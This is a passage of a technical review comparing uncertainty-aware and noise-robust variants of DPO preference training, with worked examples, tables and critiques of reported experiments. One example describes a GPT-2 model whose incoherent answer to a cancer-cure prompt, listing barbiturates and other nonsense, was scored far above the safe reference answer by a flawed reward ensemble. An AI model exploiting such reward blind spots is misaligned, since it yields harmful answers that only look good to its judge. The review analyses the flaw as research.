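Suppose β is 1 and the penalty divides the long necklace answer's reward by 1.5 and the short one's by 1.1. The shrunken rewards are 0.93 and 0.55, ln Z(x) is 0.76 and the leftover term is 0.30. For the best policy, the expression inside the sigmoid should equal the true reward gap of 0.8. Without the leftover term it equals only 0.50, so training moves past the best policy and gives the long answer too much probability.

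Houliston and colleagues reply that Z(x) is often close to 1 in practice, so its logarithm is negligible, but they give no measurements. The approximation is plausible in their experiment, where the reward models' scores averaged close to zero. In general, though, Z(x) depends on the zero point of the reward, which comparisons cannot determine. In ordinary DPO, every zero point leads to the same best policy, so we can choose the one where Z(x) equals 1. But under the multiplicative penalty, the choice changes the result, as the next table shows for the two necklace answers.

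| Change to both rewards | Long answer, before and after shrinking | Short answer, before and after shrinking | Gap after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 → 0.93 | 0.6 → 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Add 2 | 3.4 → 2.27 | 2.6 → 2.36 | −0.10 |
| Subtract 2 | −0.6 → −0.40 | −1.4 → −1.27 | 0.87 |

Annotators' choices would look the same in all three rows. Adding 2 makes the policy prefer the short answer. Subtracting 2 increases the long answer's lead from the original 0.8 to 0.87, although the long answer is more uncertain. The penalty is meant to make uncertain responses less attractive, but it shrinks rewards toward zero, which raises negative rewards and makes those responses more attractive.

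Negative rewards are also unavoidable if Z(x) is 1, unless every reward is zero, because Z(x) is the average of e^(r/(aβ)) over the reference policy's responses. The assumption that Z(x) is 1, which removes it from the loss, therefore ensures that the penalty raises the reward of some uncertain responses.

For example, if a rejected response has a negative reward, its implicit reward should end up at r/a, so the higher its uncertainty, the less its probability falls. The additive penalty instead lowers the probability of an uncertain rejected response further, as pessimism requires.

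### The strength of the penalty

The uncertainties from a reward model need not be on the same scale as DPO's implicit rewards, so Houliston and colleagues rescale them. They describe the additive penalty as roughly z% of the mean implicit reward and tested z at 10, 30 and 50. Their equation 12, however, sets it to 1 − z of the mean, which would make the "10%" penalty the strongest of the three. The multiplier that matches their description is

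α = z × mean implicit reward / mean offset

The paper's formula for the multiplicative penalty is τ = mean uncertainty / ln(1 + z), which does match the description. At z = 30%, a response of average uncertainty gets a factor of 1.3.

They update these averages with every batch during training. Implicit rewards are zero at first because the policy starts as a copy of the reference, so an offset scaled this way also starts at zero and grows as the policy moves away from the reference. The mean implicit reward can turn negative when DPO lowers the probability of both responses. Applied literally, the rule would then reverse the sign of the penalty.

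*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derives the size of the penalty from theory instead. It imagines an adversary who may make the reward distribution worse, at a cost of β times the KL divergence from the distribution that the developers believe in. If that distribution is normal, the worst the adversary can do is lower the reward to

mean − variance / (2β)

Unlike subtracting the standard deviation, this penalises large uncertainties disproportionately. At β = 0.6, a response with a standard deviation of 0.25 loses only 0.05, while one with a standard deviation of 1 loses 0.83. The coefficient depends on using the same β for the adversary as for the policy, which the paper does for simplicity.

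The paper also points out that five reward models give only a rough estimate of a variance. The typical error is about 71% of the true variance. This is a particular problem for the additive penalty, which depends on the difference between two uncertainties. When the true uncertainties are similar, much of the estimated difference could be noise.

### The GPT-2 experiment

Houliston and colleagues tested the penalties on GPT-2 Medium (355 million parameters). They used Anthropic-HH, the dialogue dataset from the original DPO experiments, with 160,800 training pairs and 8,552 test pairs. They first trained five GPT-2 reward models, each on a different random 90% of the training pairs. The ensemble agreed with the human label on about 67% of test pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

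They then fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on the chosen responses and trained it with ordinary DPO or one of the penalised versions, in a single pass through the data. They tuned β, the learning rate and the batch size for ordinary DPO, choosing a β of 0.6 from four values. They reused these settings for the penalised versions, a choice that if anything favoured ordinary DPO.

Each model answered 500 test prompts, and the ensemble scored the answers. The researchers looked separately at the 50 prompts whose chosen and rejected responses had the highest combined uncertainty. The table gives the mean scores, with the penalty strengths in the order 10%, 30% and 50%.

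| Source of the responses | 500 prompts | 50 most uncertain prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | −0.026 | −0.253 |
| DPO | −0.001 | −0.271 |
| Additive penalty | −0.005, 0.021, −0.015 | −0.300, −0.292, −0.086 |
| Multiplicative penalty | 0.056, 0.099, 0.097 | −0.069, −0.083, −0.222 |
| Summed penalty | 0.032, 0.042, 0.028 | −0.559, −0.349, −0.289 |
| Responses that annotators chose | 0.306 | −0.350 |
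| Responses that annotators rejected | −0.151 | −0.424 |

The multiplicative penalty beat DPO at all three strengths on both sets of prompts. At 30% strength, its lead on the 500 prompts was 0.100, or about six standard errors by the paper's figures. The lead is roughly a fifth of the gap in scores between the responses that annotators chose and those they rejected. If the scores are Bradley-Terry rewards, this lead corresponds to winning about 52.5% of comparisons.

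DPO itself scored only 0.025 higher than supervised fine-tuning, so the baseline gained very little from preference training. Houliston and colleagues report that they needed an extensive search to get the baseline to a satisfactory level, and suggest that Anthropic-HH may be too hard for such a small model. A method that beats this baseline might not beat DPO on a model that learns the preferences well.

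On the 50 uncertain prompts, the multiplicative penalty at 30% scored −0.083, against −0.271 for DPO. The summed penalty did worse than DPO at every strength. If the improvement came from weaker updates on uncertain pairs, the summed penalty should have done well on these prompts, since it is the only one of the three that always weakens those updates. The ranking suggests that the multiplicative penalty helped for some other reason.

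One possible explanation is the change in β. With equal uncertainties, a factor of 1.3 is the same as raising β from 0.6 to 0.78, which was not in the search. The search did include β = 1, which was rejected. That counts somewhat against this explanation, but only a DPO run at β = 0.78 could settle it. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reports such a control, run by setting the uncertainty scale to 1 for every prompt. Its method divides the margin by that scale, whereas this one multiplies it.

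The weakest summed penalty did the most harm on the uncertain prompts, which is the oddest pattern in the table. It would make more sense if the researchers had trained with equation 12 as printed, because the "10%" run would then have had the strongest penalty. The paper does not make clear which formula they used.

The researchers also varied the sampling temperature and scored 200 responses at each setting. The multiplicative and summed penalties beat DPO at every temperature, and DPO's scores fell the most as the temperature moved away from its best value. They present this as evidence of robustness to over-optimization, but the experiment measured quality only by these scores, so it could not detect over-optimization.

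### The ensemble as judge

The five reward models both supplied the uncertainties for training and scored the results. This is less circular than it sounds, because the penalties used only the models' disagreement, so training did not directly optimise the policies for the scores used to evaluate them. But any flaw the five models share would affect both training and evaluation. The result at 30% is also the best of nine penalised runs, selected on the same prompts used to report it.

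One of the paper's sample prompts shows how serious the blind spots were. The user asks which herbs can cure their cancer. The response that annotators chose warns against using herbs and recommends looking up proper treatments, and the ensemble scored it 0.648. The model with the 10% additive penalty listed essential oils, barbiturates, raisins and "Lampshade" among the options, and its answer scored 3.125. The answers from all nine penalised models and the model with supervised fine-tuning alone scored higher than the chosen response. Only the DPO model's answer scored lower, at −0.270. It was two sentences long and promised some suggestions but gave none.

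The ensemble's uncertainty, measured as the spread among its five models, was 0.272 for the incoherent answer and 0.249 for the chosen response, so subtracting it would have left the incoherent answer far ahead. The models all made the same mistake. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* mentions earlier evidence that ensembles can share failure modes in this way. These five models had the same architecture, and any two shared most of their training data.

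This is a single prompt, but the averages on the 50 uncertain prompts support the same conclusion. On those prompts, the ensemble scored GPT-2's answers after supervised fine-tuning higher than the responses annotators chose. It seems unlikely that such a small model wrote better answers. The ensemble was least reliable on the uncertain prompts, where a method for uncertain pairs most needs a reliable judge.

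The reported standard errors are also hard to believe. Going from 500 prompts to 50 should make a standard error about 3.2 times as large (√10), so DPO's should rise from 0.011 to about 0.035, but the paper reports 0.012. The scores could vary only about a third as much on uncertain prompts, but the paper does not explain why they would.

The cancer answers raise the same doubt. For the 10% additive model, a standard error of 0.012 over 500 prompts implies that individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.27. The score for its answer to the cancer prompt would then be more than 11 standard deviations above its average, so either that prompt is extremely unusual or the standard errors are too small.

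With standard errors of 0.035, the lead of 0.188 on the uncertain prompts would still be nearly four standard errors. But these errors measure only the variation between prompts. Houliston and colleagues mention no repeated training runs, so it isn't known how much the scores would change if they retrained the model with a different random seed.

The researchers computed ensemble statistics on the test set by turning each reward model's two scores for a pair into probabilities that add up to 1. If two models give the chosen response 0.7 and 0.6, for example, they must give the rejected one 0.3 and 0.4. The standard deviation across the five models is therefore always the same for both responses, and the average standard deviations that the paper reports for the two agree to nine decimal places.

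The paper does not specify whether the training penalties came from these probabilities or from the raw scores. If they came from the probabilities, every additive offset was zero apart from rounding errors. The scaling rule would then have magnified those errors, because it divides by the mean offset, which would have been close to zero. In that case, the additive models would have been ordinary DPO models, perhaps with some noise added.

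That would explain why they scored about the same as DPO on the 500 prompts. It would also mean that the increase from −0.271 to −0.086 on the uncertain prompts, at a strength of 50%, came from chance or magnified rounding errors. That increase is nearly as large as the multiplicative penalty's lead. Even if training used the raw scores, the offsets may often have been tiny. On the cancer prompt, for example, the chosen and rejected responses had uncertainties of 0.249 and 0.246.

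### IPO and replications

The penalties might suit IPO better than DPO because IPO has a finite target, an implicit margin of ½, even when a pair has only one label. The additive penalty would change this target to ½ − u(chosen) + u(rejected). The multiplicative penalty would change it to ½/a for equally uncertain responses, or 0.38 at a = 1.3. An uncertain pair could then have a lower target than a certain one, which neither IPO nor penalised DPO achieves with one label per pair. With the multiplicative penalty, the first update would still be 1.3 times as large as IPO's, but updates would be smaller than IPO's once the margin passed 0.22.

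Houliston and colleagues derive both losses, but each has a stray minus sign in front of the square, so minimising it as printed would push the margin further from the target. They write that they evaluated the IPO versions empirically, yet the paper contains no IPO results and its conclusion leaves developing these versions to further work.

Houliston and colleagues presented the paper at a NeurIPS 2024 workshop on fine-tuning, and no independent replication seems to have followed. Later work cites the method without testing it. Liu and colleagues list it among pessimistic approaches, but in the results they highlight, they compare their own method with ordinary DPO and an adaptation of another method, ROPO. Khorasani and colleagues compare their objective with nine others, none from Houliston and colleagues. Barla and colleagues, who use an ensemble of policies, name two other methods as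 the previous pessimistic versions of DPO.

A replication would take little compute or effort, since the models are small and the paper links to its code. Whoever runs it would have to choose between two DPO learning rates, because the paper gives 10⁻⁷ in the main text and 10⁻⁶ in an appendix table. Using several random seeds, a DPO run at β = 0.78 and a judge that had no part in the training would address most of the objections to the original experiment.

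## Soft labels, weights, offsets and scales

The multiplicative penalty enlarges the first update on an uncertain pair and lowers the margin at which training converges. Other methods change these two quantities in different combinations. A soft label replaces the binary label with a probability, and a weight multiplies the pair's loss. An offset adds or subtracts a fixed number inside the sigmoid, and a scale divides the margin.

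The table compares them on one pair. The first update is the size of the loss's slope at a margin of zero, leaving out the common factor β. The table gives the best margins for many labels that split 60–40 and for a single label. Both are calculated by treating every label the same way, whichever response it favours.

| Method | Loss for one label | First update | Best margin, 60–40 split | Best margin, one label |
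|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −ln σ(ρ) | 0.500 | 0.405 | No limit |
| Soft label of 90% | −0.9 ln σ(ρ) − 0.1 ln σ(−ρ) | 0.400 | 0.323 | 2.20 |
| Weight of 0.7 | −0.7 ln σ(ρ) | 0.350 | 0.405 | No limit |
| Offset of 0.5, subtracted | −ln σ(ρ − 0.5) | 0.622 | 0.533 | No limit |
| Offset of 0.5, added | −ln σ(ρ + 0.5) | 0.378 | 0.326 | No limit |
| Scale of 1.3 | −ln σ(ρ/1.3) | 0.385 | 0.527 | No limit |
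| Multiplicative penalty, a = 1.3 | −ln σ(1.3ρ) | 0.650 | 0.312 | No limit |

Only the soft label gives a finite margin when the pair has one label. The other methods change how fast the margin grows, so over-confidence returns if training continues long enough. A weight shrinks the gradients from both sides of a split vote equally, so it leaves the best margin at 0.405.

### Conservative DPO

Eric Mitchell proposed conservative DPO in a 2023 note on noisy preferences. It assumes that a share ε of the labels is wrong and gives the opposite label that much influence:

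L = −(1 − ε) ln σ(ρ) − ε ln σ(−ρ)

For a single label, this loss is lowest at ρ = logit(1 − ε). Above that margin, the update reduces ρ. Since ε is the same for every pair, close and obvious preferences have the same cap.

Margin matching preference optimization (MMPO) varies the cap by setting each soft label according to the stated strength of the preference. Khorasani and colleagues reproduced it on HelpSteer3, which rates preferences from 1 (slight) to 3 (strong). In tuning runs, they tried several sets of targets, including one with a target of only 57% for slight preferences. The sharpest set, with targets of 90%, 98.8% and 99.9% for the three strengths, did best. Even with these targets, the 8-billion-parameter MMPO model won only 45.75% of comparisons with ordinary DPO on 800 test prompts.

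One reason may be that annotators can agree on which response is better even when their preference is slight. Khorasani and colleagues set aside one annotator's vote on HelpSteer3 pairs where all the others agreed, then checked whether that vote matched. When the others' average preference strength was 1.5 or less, it matched 96% of the time, so a 57% target would have been much too low. When their average strength was higher, all 3,929 votes matched. Raw human judgements are rarely that consistent, so the publishers had probably filtered out dissenting votes before releasing the data.

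### A 60–40 split read as noise

Conservative DPO hedges against wrong labels but does not undo their effect. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan tried to undo it in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024). Their loss reverses the sign of the second term and rescales the result:

L = (−(1 − ε) ln σ(ρ) + ε ln σ(−ρ)) / (1 − 2ε)

If annotators flip a share ε of their labels at random, this loss averaged over the flips equals the ordinary DPO loss on the correct label. The correction therefore changes an observed share s in favour of a response to (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε). The table applies both methods to the same 60–40 vote.

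| Assumed share of wrong labels | Corrected share for the majority's choice | Best margin, robust DPO | Best margin, conservative DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 10% | 62.5% | 0.511 | 0.323 |
| 20% | 66.7% | 0.693 | 0.241 |
| 30% | 75% | 1.099 | 0.160 |
| 40% | 100% | No limit | 0.080 |

Suppose 60% of readers want the long necklace answer and 40% want the short one. A margin of 0.405 correctly represents this ambiguity. Now suppose every reader wants the long answer, but 40% of the labels are mistakes. The model should then prefer the long answer with certainty, and robust DPO with ε = 0.4 trains it to do so. Both cases produce the same 60/40 split in the labels. If a developer assumes the labels are wrong when readers actually disagree, the model is trained to treat the minority's preference as an error.

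### Unbiased DPO

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, adopt the second reading explicitly. They assume that without errors the better response would win every time. Their unbiased DPO loss is

L = −ln((e^ρ + c) / (e^ρ + 1)), where c = ε/(1 − ε)

Apart from a constant, this loss is the negative logarithm of (1 − ε)σ(ρ) + εσ(−ρ), the probability of the recorded label when labels can be wrong. With many labels, it has the same best margin as robust DPO, but a single label produces very different updates under the two losses. The next table shows the size of the update at ε = 0.1, with negative values for updates that lower the margin.

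| Margin ρ | DPO | Conservative | Robust | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.882 | 1.107 | 0.124 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.781 | 1.006 | 0.430 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.400 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.019 | 0.244 | 0.104 |
| 4 | 0.018 | −0.082 | 0.143 | 0.016 |

Robust DPO makes larger updates than DPO at every margin. Its update never falls below 0.125, so the model becomes over-confident about a pair with one label faster than it does under DPO. Unbiased DPO's update fades when the model strongly contradicts the label, which is what Houliston and colleagues wanted from their penalties. The drawback is that a correct label has just as little effect when the model is badly wrong.

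The true share of wrong labels is unknown, so Wang and colleagues treat c as a setting to tune. They prove that setting it too high does no harm under their assumptions, because the model's probability for the right answer still approaches 1. They call this property downward compatibility and recommend a value high enough to cover the worst noise in the data. This property is a hazard for ambiguous preferences, because if developers assume 40% errors, every pair on which at least 60% of people agree gets an unlimited margin.

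As motivation, Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that 20% to 40% of the pairs in real datasets are noisy. Many of the annotators who disagreed in HelpSteer2 and MultiPref seemed to have good reasons, so some of the pairs counted as noisy could reflect real differences of opinion.

The experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues and the Reddit summarisation data. The researchers flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels, and GPT-5 compared each trained model's responses with those of the supervised fine-tuned model it started from. The table gives the win rates for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

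| Method | Dialogue: 0%, 20%, 40% flipped | Summaries: 0%, 20%, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4, 80.4, 69.8 | 72.2, 64.6, 56.1 |
| Conservative DPO | 85.3, 80.2, 70.9 | 69.6, 61.0, 57.0 |
| IPO | 85.6, 89.3, 80.0 | 86.5, 80.3, 69.3 |
| Robust DPO | 88.0, 89.3, 84.4 | 85.9, 83.5, 77.3 |
| Unbiased DPO | 90.8, 90.4, 85.6 | 86.3, 85.3, 77.2 |

With 40% of labels flipped, robust and unbiased DPO beat ordinary DPO by 15 to 21 points. Both methods assume exactly this kind of random flipping, so they should do best here. Without added flips, unbiased DPO gained 14.1 points over DPO on summaries, but IPO gained 14.3 without modeling wrong labels. Label noise may therefore not be the main reason DPO did badly there.

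Unbiased DPO also had the highest win rates on UltraFeedback with two 8-billion-parameter models, at 74.3% and 60.6%, compared with 65.4% and 56.3% for DPO. Wang and colleagues did not test any of the methods on pairs on which people were known to disagree.

### Weights when pairs share parameters

A weight doesn't change the best margin for an isolated pair, but it matters when one parameter has to fit many pairs. The model that can detect only length, for example, learns a margin of 0.405 when long answers win 60% of the pairs. If the pairs that long answers win have an average weight of 0.6 and the rest have an average weight of 0.9, the two groups have the same total weight and the learned margin falls to zero.

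*TUR-DPO* states that weighted training finds the correct preference probabilities, given enough data, if the weights do not depend on which response won. The paper also warns against computing weights from the model being trained, because pairs that the model already favours could gain weight and reinforce its existing errors.

The weights in *TUR-DPO* come from the reasoning in each response. A language model breaks the response into claims and draws a small graph of which claims support which. It does this three times with slightly different prompts or sampling temperatures, and the variation among the graphs serves as the epistemic part of the uncertainty. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of a verifier's estimates that each claim is true. Both parts concern the soundness of an answer, which is a different matter from what people prefer. If ū is the average uncertainty of the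 two responses, the weight is

w = 1.2 / (1 + ū), kept between 0.05 and 1

A pair has full weight until ū exceeds 0.2, and half weight at ū = 1.4.

Like the weights in Conformal Feedback Alignment, *TUR-DPO*'s uncertainty weights depend only on the responses, so flipping a label does not change them. The paper tests robustness to noise on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Flipping 20% of the training labels reduced DPO's score from 58.7% to 47.6% and *TUR-DPO*'s from 62.8% to 55.9%. The paper credits the uncertainty weights with the smaller drop, but they could not have picked out the flipped pairs.

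### Offsets with opposite signs

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell introduced an offset in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) so that DPO could use the strength of a preference:

L = −ln σ(ρ − m)

The required margin m is larger when the chosen response is much better than the rejected one. Khorasani and colleagues reproduced the method with m equal to 0.75 times the stated strength, which makes the first updates 0.68, 0.82 and 0.90 for strengths of 1, 2 and 3, compared with 0.5 for DPO. On a pair whose labels split 60–40, a required margin of 0.75 would raise the best margin from 0.405 to 0.62. The offset therefore makes the model more confident on every pair, with the smallest increase on slight preferences.

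*TUR-DPO* has an offset too, with the opposite sign. Each response gets a score s, which combines factual accuracy and the structure of the reasoning and subtracts half the uncertainty. At the default settings the loss is

L = −w ln σ(ρ + s(chosen) − s(rejected))

The paper presents this as a reward for well-structured answers. As printed, however, the loss produces its smallest updates for the labels that its scores support. If the chosen response scores one point higher, the first update before weighting is 0.27. It would be 0.73 with the sign used by Amini and colleagues. If the chosen response scores one point lower, the two values are swapped.

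The weight partly counteracts the offset's effect on uncertain responses. Suppose the chosen response has an uncertainty of 1, the rejected one has none, and the two are otherwise equal. The offset raises the first update from 0.50 to 0.62, and the weight of 0.8 brings it back to 0.50. If the rejected response is the uncertain one instead, the offset and weight together lower the update from 0.50 to 0.30.

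An ablation on GSM8K separates the two components. It also measures calibration error, based on the confidence of the verifier and an AI judge.

| Version | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58.7% | 0.101 |
| Weight only | 58.9% | 0.091 |
| Offset only | 60.3% | 0.105 |
| Weight and offset | 62.8% | 0.087 |

The weight alone improved calibration but added only 0.2 points of accuracy, or about three of the 1,319 test problems. The offset alone added 1.6 points, but this is weak evidence for the value of uncertainty because the offset also uses a verifier's judgement of whether claims are true, which DPO does not use. The two together added 4.1 points, more than twice the sum of their separate gains, and the paper does not explain why.

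### Opposed assumptions behind scales and penalties

Dividing the margin by a scale looks like the multiplicative penalty in reverse, and it follows from a different account of what uncertainty does. Khorasani and colleagues start from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the noise in people's choices varies by prompt:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r(A) − r(B)) / q)

A large q pulls the vote toward 50% even when the reward gap is large. To recover the gap, the model has to learn a margin larger than the log-odds of the vote. A 60–40 vote has log-odds of 0.405, so with q = 2 the best margin is 2 × 0.405 = 0.81.

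The multiplicative penalty assumes that the votes follow the ordinary Bradley-Terry model but the reward estimate may be wrong. The policy should therefore act on only part of the estimated reward. At a = 2, the best margin is 0.20. With β at 0.1, ordinary DPO multiplies the odds of the majority's choice by 58. The multiplier is about 3,300 with the scale and 7.6 with the penalty.

A scale makes sense if annotators tire of long technical prompts and answer carelessly, since their votes then understate a real preference. If the prompt is ambiguous and readers want different things, a scale exaggerates the majority's preference. Annotators disagree in both cases, so a developer has to decide what caused the disagreement before putting a measure of it into one of these formulas.

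Scaling does not have to make the first update smaller. Khorasani and colleagues describe an earlier method, Ada-DPO, that divides the margin by q and also multiplies the loss by q. This restores the first update to 0.5 and keeps the larger best margin.

### The two forms of UNM-DPO

Votes alone cannot determine q, because doubling both the rewards and q leaves every choice probability the same. Uncertainty-normalized margin DPO (UNM-DPO), which Khorasani and colleagues introduced in September 2026, adds information from stated preference strengths. It has two forms:

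- advantage-only: L = −ln σ(ρ/q − m)
- whole-residual: L = −ln σ((ρ − m)/q)

The required margin m is 1, 2 or 3, depending on the strength of the preference. For a slight preference (m = 1) on a prompt with q = 2, the expression inside the sigmoid becomes positive once ρ exceeds 2 in the advantage-only form and 1 in the whole-residual form. In the whole-residual form, q affects only how sharply the loss responds to a shortfall, not the required margin.

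Most prompts have only one pair, so the researchers learn a single function that predicts q from the prompt:

1. They divide the training prompts into five groups and train five auxiliary models with q = 1, each on four of the groups.
2. For every pair, they compute the implicit margin under the auxiliary model that did not train on that prompt.
3. They fit a small network that outputs q, using the whole-residual loss with these margins held fixed. The network keeps q between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts, and a small penalty discourages values far from 1.
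4. They freeze the network and train the final model.

A smaller q lowers the loss when an auxiliary model's margin exceeds the required one, and a larger q lowers it when the margin falls short. The network therefore learns to give a high q to the types of prompt on which models fall short of the labelled strength. Careless annotators, a difficult task or a weak auxiliary model could each cause such a shortfall. Khorasani and colleagues accept this and do not claim that q measures noise in the labels.

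### When the data determine the scale

Khorasani and colleagues also prove when the whole-residual model determines q for a single prompt. Suppose we knew the value inside the sigmoid for each comparison. Those values fix q, and the reward gaps with it, exactly when there is no way to give each response one number h such that

m = h(chosen) − h(rejected)

for every comparison. If such numbers exist, a change in the rewards can hide any change in q.

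Three comparisons can be enough to determine q. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C, each with a required margin of 1. The reward gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so adding the first two values inside the sigmoid and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves −(1 + 1 − 1)/q. If the three values are 0.25, 0.25 and 1, the result is −0.5, so q must be 2. If the required margin between A and C were 2 instead, the margins would also cancel and any q would fit.

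A prompt with one pair of different responses never meets the condition, because h can be m for the chosen response and 0 for the rejected one. In the HelpSteer3 training data, 22,112 of 22,756 prompts have only one such pair. Just 12 prompts meet the condition there, and none do in HelpSteer2. The theorem therefore gives almost no support to the scales the researchers used, which depend on similarities between prompts.

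### What the scale adds to the results

The strongest version of UNM-DPO uses the whole-residual form and divides each response's log-ratio by its number of tokens. Khorasani and colleagues used it to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model on HelpSteer3. Against ordinary DPO, the resulting model won 68.00% of comparisons on 400 prompts and 65.31% on another 800, as judged by a separate reward model. The researchers had used the 400 prompts to choose among variants, so the 65.31% figure is more reliable.

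On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions, GPT-4.1 compared the models' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. After a correction for length, this version won 21.62% of comparisons and ordinary DPO won 16.39%.

These gains come from three changes combined. The first four rows of the table add the changes one at a time, and the last two use the offset and the scale without length normalization.

| Version | Wins against DPO, 400 prompts | Wins against DPO, 800 prompts | AlpacaEval |
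|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.00% | 50.00% | 16.39% |
| With strength offset | 58.13% | 54.75% | 15.72% |
| With offset and length normalization | 62.00% | 56.56% | 17.83% |
| With offset, length normalization and scale | 68.00% | 65.31% | 21.62% |
| Offset and scale, whole-residual | 59.38% | 55.81% | 16.98% |
| Offset and scale, advantage-only | 54.50% | 53.31% | 15.80% |

On the 800 prompts, the offset added 4.75 points, length normalization 1.81 and the scale 8.75. The scale also accounts for 3.79 of the 5.23 points gained on AlpacaEval. In a direct comparison on the same 800 prompts, the model with the learned scale beat the one with q = 1 in 57.69% of cases (95% confidence interval 54.31% to 61.00%).

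Without length normalization, the scale helped the 8-billion-parameter model much less. The whole-residual form scored about one point higher than the offset alone, and the advantage-only form scored lower. This may be because an ordinary log-ratio is a sum over tokens. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in a simplified case, a prompt whose responses vary more in length gets a larger q even if nothing else differs. But the comparison is confounded because the whole-residual model without length normalization used a scale from 1-billion-parameter auxiliary models.

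The scale also adds a lot of computation. The five auxiliary models for the 8-billion-parameter runs needed a total of 1,133 training updates, while each final model, including the DPO baseline, had 150. At 128 pairs per update, 150 updates cover only about half of the HelpSteer3 pairs. Khorasani and colleagues did not test whether DPO would do as well with the same total computation. The main comparisons also use one training seed, and the confidence intervals cover only the variation between prompts.

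Results from an earlier variant cast doubt on whether the benefit depends on measuring uncertainty. The researchers trained networks to predict from the prompt how widely annotators' ratings would vary, and turned the predictions into scales. On held-out pairs, the correlation between predicted and actual variation was only 0.015. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with these scales still won 54.44% of comparisons with DPO on the 800 prompts. The same model won 50.62% with the offset alone and 55.88% with the whole-residual scale of UNM-DPO. These differences are close to the sampling error, but a scale that contained almost no information about disagreement did nearly as well as the one fitted to the auxiliary models' margins.

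## Training for the worst plausible preferences

The penalties that Houliston and colleagues built from a reward-model ensemble adjust one pair at a time. Other methods train a policy to do well even under the least favourable rewards or preference probabilities that the data leave plausible. Some come with proofs of how much data they need. These methods mainly protect against scarce data and do much less about real disagreement.

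### Two responses with nearly equal rewards

This example shows the risky choice that Barla and colleagues warn about. Suppose response A has an estimated reward of 1.05 with a standard deviation of 1.0, and response B has an estimated reward of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.1. DPO and RLHF favour A. A pessimistic method that subtracts one standard deviation scores A at 0.05 and B at 0.90, so it chooses B.

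If the estimates are unbiased, A is still slightly better on average, so this example justifies caution only for someone who dislikes risk. The argument for caution is stronger when a language model can choose from many responses. Suppose 100 poorly known responses all have a true reward of 0, and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5, so a policy that maximises the estimate will choose that response over B. Subtracting one standard deviation from each estimate still favours that response (1.5 against 0.9), but subtracting two favours B (0.5 against 0.8).

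### Coverage

Coverage describes how well the training responses represent what a policy would write. If both responses in every pair came from the reference policy, the coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C(π) = average of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) over responses y from π

A lower coefficient means better coverage. The reference policy has a coefficient of 1. A policy that writes only the best tenth of the reference policy's responses, in the same proportions, has a coefficient of 10. A policy that always gives the same 70-token answer, whose log-probability under the reference policy is −49, has a coefficient of about 2 × 10^21.

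The coefficient C limits how much less accurate a reward estimate can become when the policy changes. Suppose the estimated reward gaps have a root-mean-square error of 0.2 on pairs from the reference policy. If one response in each pair comes from a new policy instead, the average error is at most 0.2 × √C, or about 0.63 when C is 10.

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. Under a single-policy guarantee, the trained model comes close to any policy that the data cover well, and the number of comparisons it needs grows only with that policy's coefficient, so data on good responses are enough. Under an all-policy guarantee, which is the only kind DPO has, the number grows with the largest coefficient of any policy that training could produce, so the data must cover bad responses too.

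Training can go wrong by underrating a good policy or by overrating the policy it selects. Data on good responses limit the underrating, but limiting the overrating requires either data covering all responses or a penalty that grows as fast as the possible overrating.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

The KL penalty grows too slowly to do this. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second penalty to RLHF's objective, β × (C(π) − 1)/2, which charges the policy directly for poor coverage. The quantity (C(π) − 1)/2 is the chi-squared divergence, so they call the method chi-squared preference optimization (χPO). If z is the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), the same steps that lead from RLHF to DPO give the loss

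L = −ln σ(β(z_chosen + ln z_chosen) − β(z_rejected + ln z_rejected))

DPO's loss has only the logarithms. Huang and colleagues also clip the expression inside the sigmoid to a fixed range. They keep the KL penalty because the chi-squared penalty alone can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, which makes the formula for the reward fail.

The table shows how a response's implicit reward changes with its probability at β = 0.1, measured from the start of training.

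| Probability relative to the start | Implicit reward, DPO | Implicit reward, χPO |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | −0.23 | −0.32 |
| Unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| 10 times | 0.23 | 1.13 |
| 100 times | 0.46 | 10.4 |
| 1,000 times | 0.69 | 100.6 |

Under χPO, a modest rise in probability can represent a large reward. If rewards span a range R, the best policy under the KL penalty alone can make a response up to about e^(R/β) times as probable as before. With both penalties, the limit is about 1 + R/β. At R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit is about 22,000 with the KL penalty alone and about 11 with both.

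The new penalty restrains increases in z but not decreases. When z is well below 1, z + ln z is almost the same as ln z, so log-ratios of −5 and −15 give a margin of 1.0 under both losses. χPO can therefore still reduce its loss while the chosen response becomes less probable. The proof assumes that the implicit rewards of all responses stay within a fixed range of one another, but the loss covers only the responses in the data.

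Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four possible responses. The reference policy gives a safe response, worth 0.5, half the time and a worthless one nearly half the time. It gives each of two rare responses with probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, but they can be told apart only from comparisons that include them. With n = 100, about 13% of datasets include neither, and the fitted reward may then be higher for the worthless one. In that case, with β = 0.05, DPO gives the worthless rare response over 99% of the time, while χPO gives it 5% of the time and the safe response 95% of the time. Tuning β makes DPO give the safe response more often, but at most 83% of the time, when β is about 0.22.

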